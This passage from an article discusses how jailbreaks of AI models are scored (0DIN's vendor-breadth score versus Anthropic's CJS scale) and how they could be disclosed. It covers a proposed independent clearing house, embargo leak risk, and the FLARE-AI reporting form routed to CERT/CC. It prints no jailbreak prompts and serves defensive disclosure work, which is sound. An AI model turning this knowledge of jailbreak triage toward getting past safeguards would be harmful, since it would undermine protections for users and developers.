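0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a rival to the CJS scale. Mozilla's AI security team scores each jailbreak out of ten and bases 40% of the score on how many vendors and models are affected. A technique earns 2.5 points if it works on all five vendors tested and 0.5 if it works on only one. CJS breadth counts targets and tasks instead. 0DIN's score is therefore more useful for deciding how many developers to warn, while the CJS scale is more useful for judging what an attacker would gain.

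Anthropic presented the CJS scale for rating jailbreaks as an early draft and invited criticism. Resilient Cyber, whose writer has worked on an alternative scale at the security group OWASP, warns against relying on any such score. CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, does not account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases repair deadlines on it. The same jailbreak matters far more on an agent that can change a company's live systems than on a customer-service chatbot. The writer would also rather see an independent standards group own the scale than the companies whose models it grades.

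### A clearing house and a common form

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house for jailbreaks, similar to CERT/CC for software but with a wider role. It would take reports year-round from people whose identity it had checked, and grade them by a published standard. It would then warn all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish their findings, pay them from a developer-supported fund, and release figures on how many jailbreaks were reported and how long each developer took to fix them.

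A neutral body would remove the worst conflict of interest, since the developer would no longer judge reports about itself. Warning everyone together would also be fairer than 0DIN's practice of giving subscribers early notice. But each extra recipient is another chance of a leak. If 12 organisations each have a 2% chance of leaking a jailbreak during the embargo, independently of one another, the chance that at least one does is

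1 − 0.98^12 ≈ 22%.

The 2% figure is invented. The clearing house could reduce the risk by sending full prompts only to developers whose models the jailbreak affects, and a general description to other recipients. It would also have to choose between waiting for the slowest developer, which could delay publication for everyone, and publishing while that developer's users are still exposed.

Parts of this already exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an arrangement for its members to share information, though how much they use it is not public. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to take part in a federal clearing house for cybersecurity vulnerabilities that an executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for.

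The most concrete step is FLARE-AI, a free reporting system that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues released on 1 July 2026. They designed it with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Someone who finds a flaw first says whether it has caused harm, whether somebody could abuse it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form rejects the report and directs the finder to the right authorities, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the form has six required questions and up to 24 optional ones, and it produces a machine-readable report. The finder can download the report or choose who receives it.

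One destination is CERT/CC's VINCE platform. There, a jailbreak could go through the same process as a software flaw, with a review, coordinated warnings and a public note. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon, who advised the project, says someone who spots a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether other vendors share the weakness. CERT/CC's staff can check this.

At launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration site, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. It stores nothing by default, which reduces the risk that one break-in would expose a collection of unfixed jailbreaks, though every recipient still holds a copy of the report. Its makers had tested the form with security researchers, who used it to report real flaws, but had not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

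The form also cannot force a developer to reply, grade a report fairly or fix anything, and it cannot release a tester from a confidentiality agreement. A researcher who has joined one of the weapons bounties may still need the company's permission to send the same jailbreak to CERT/CC.
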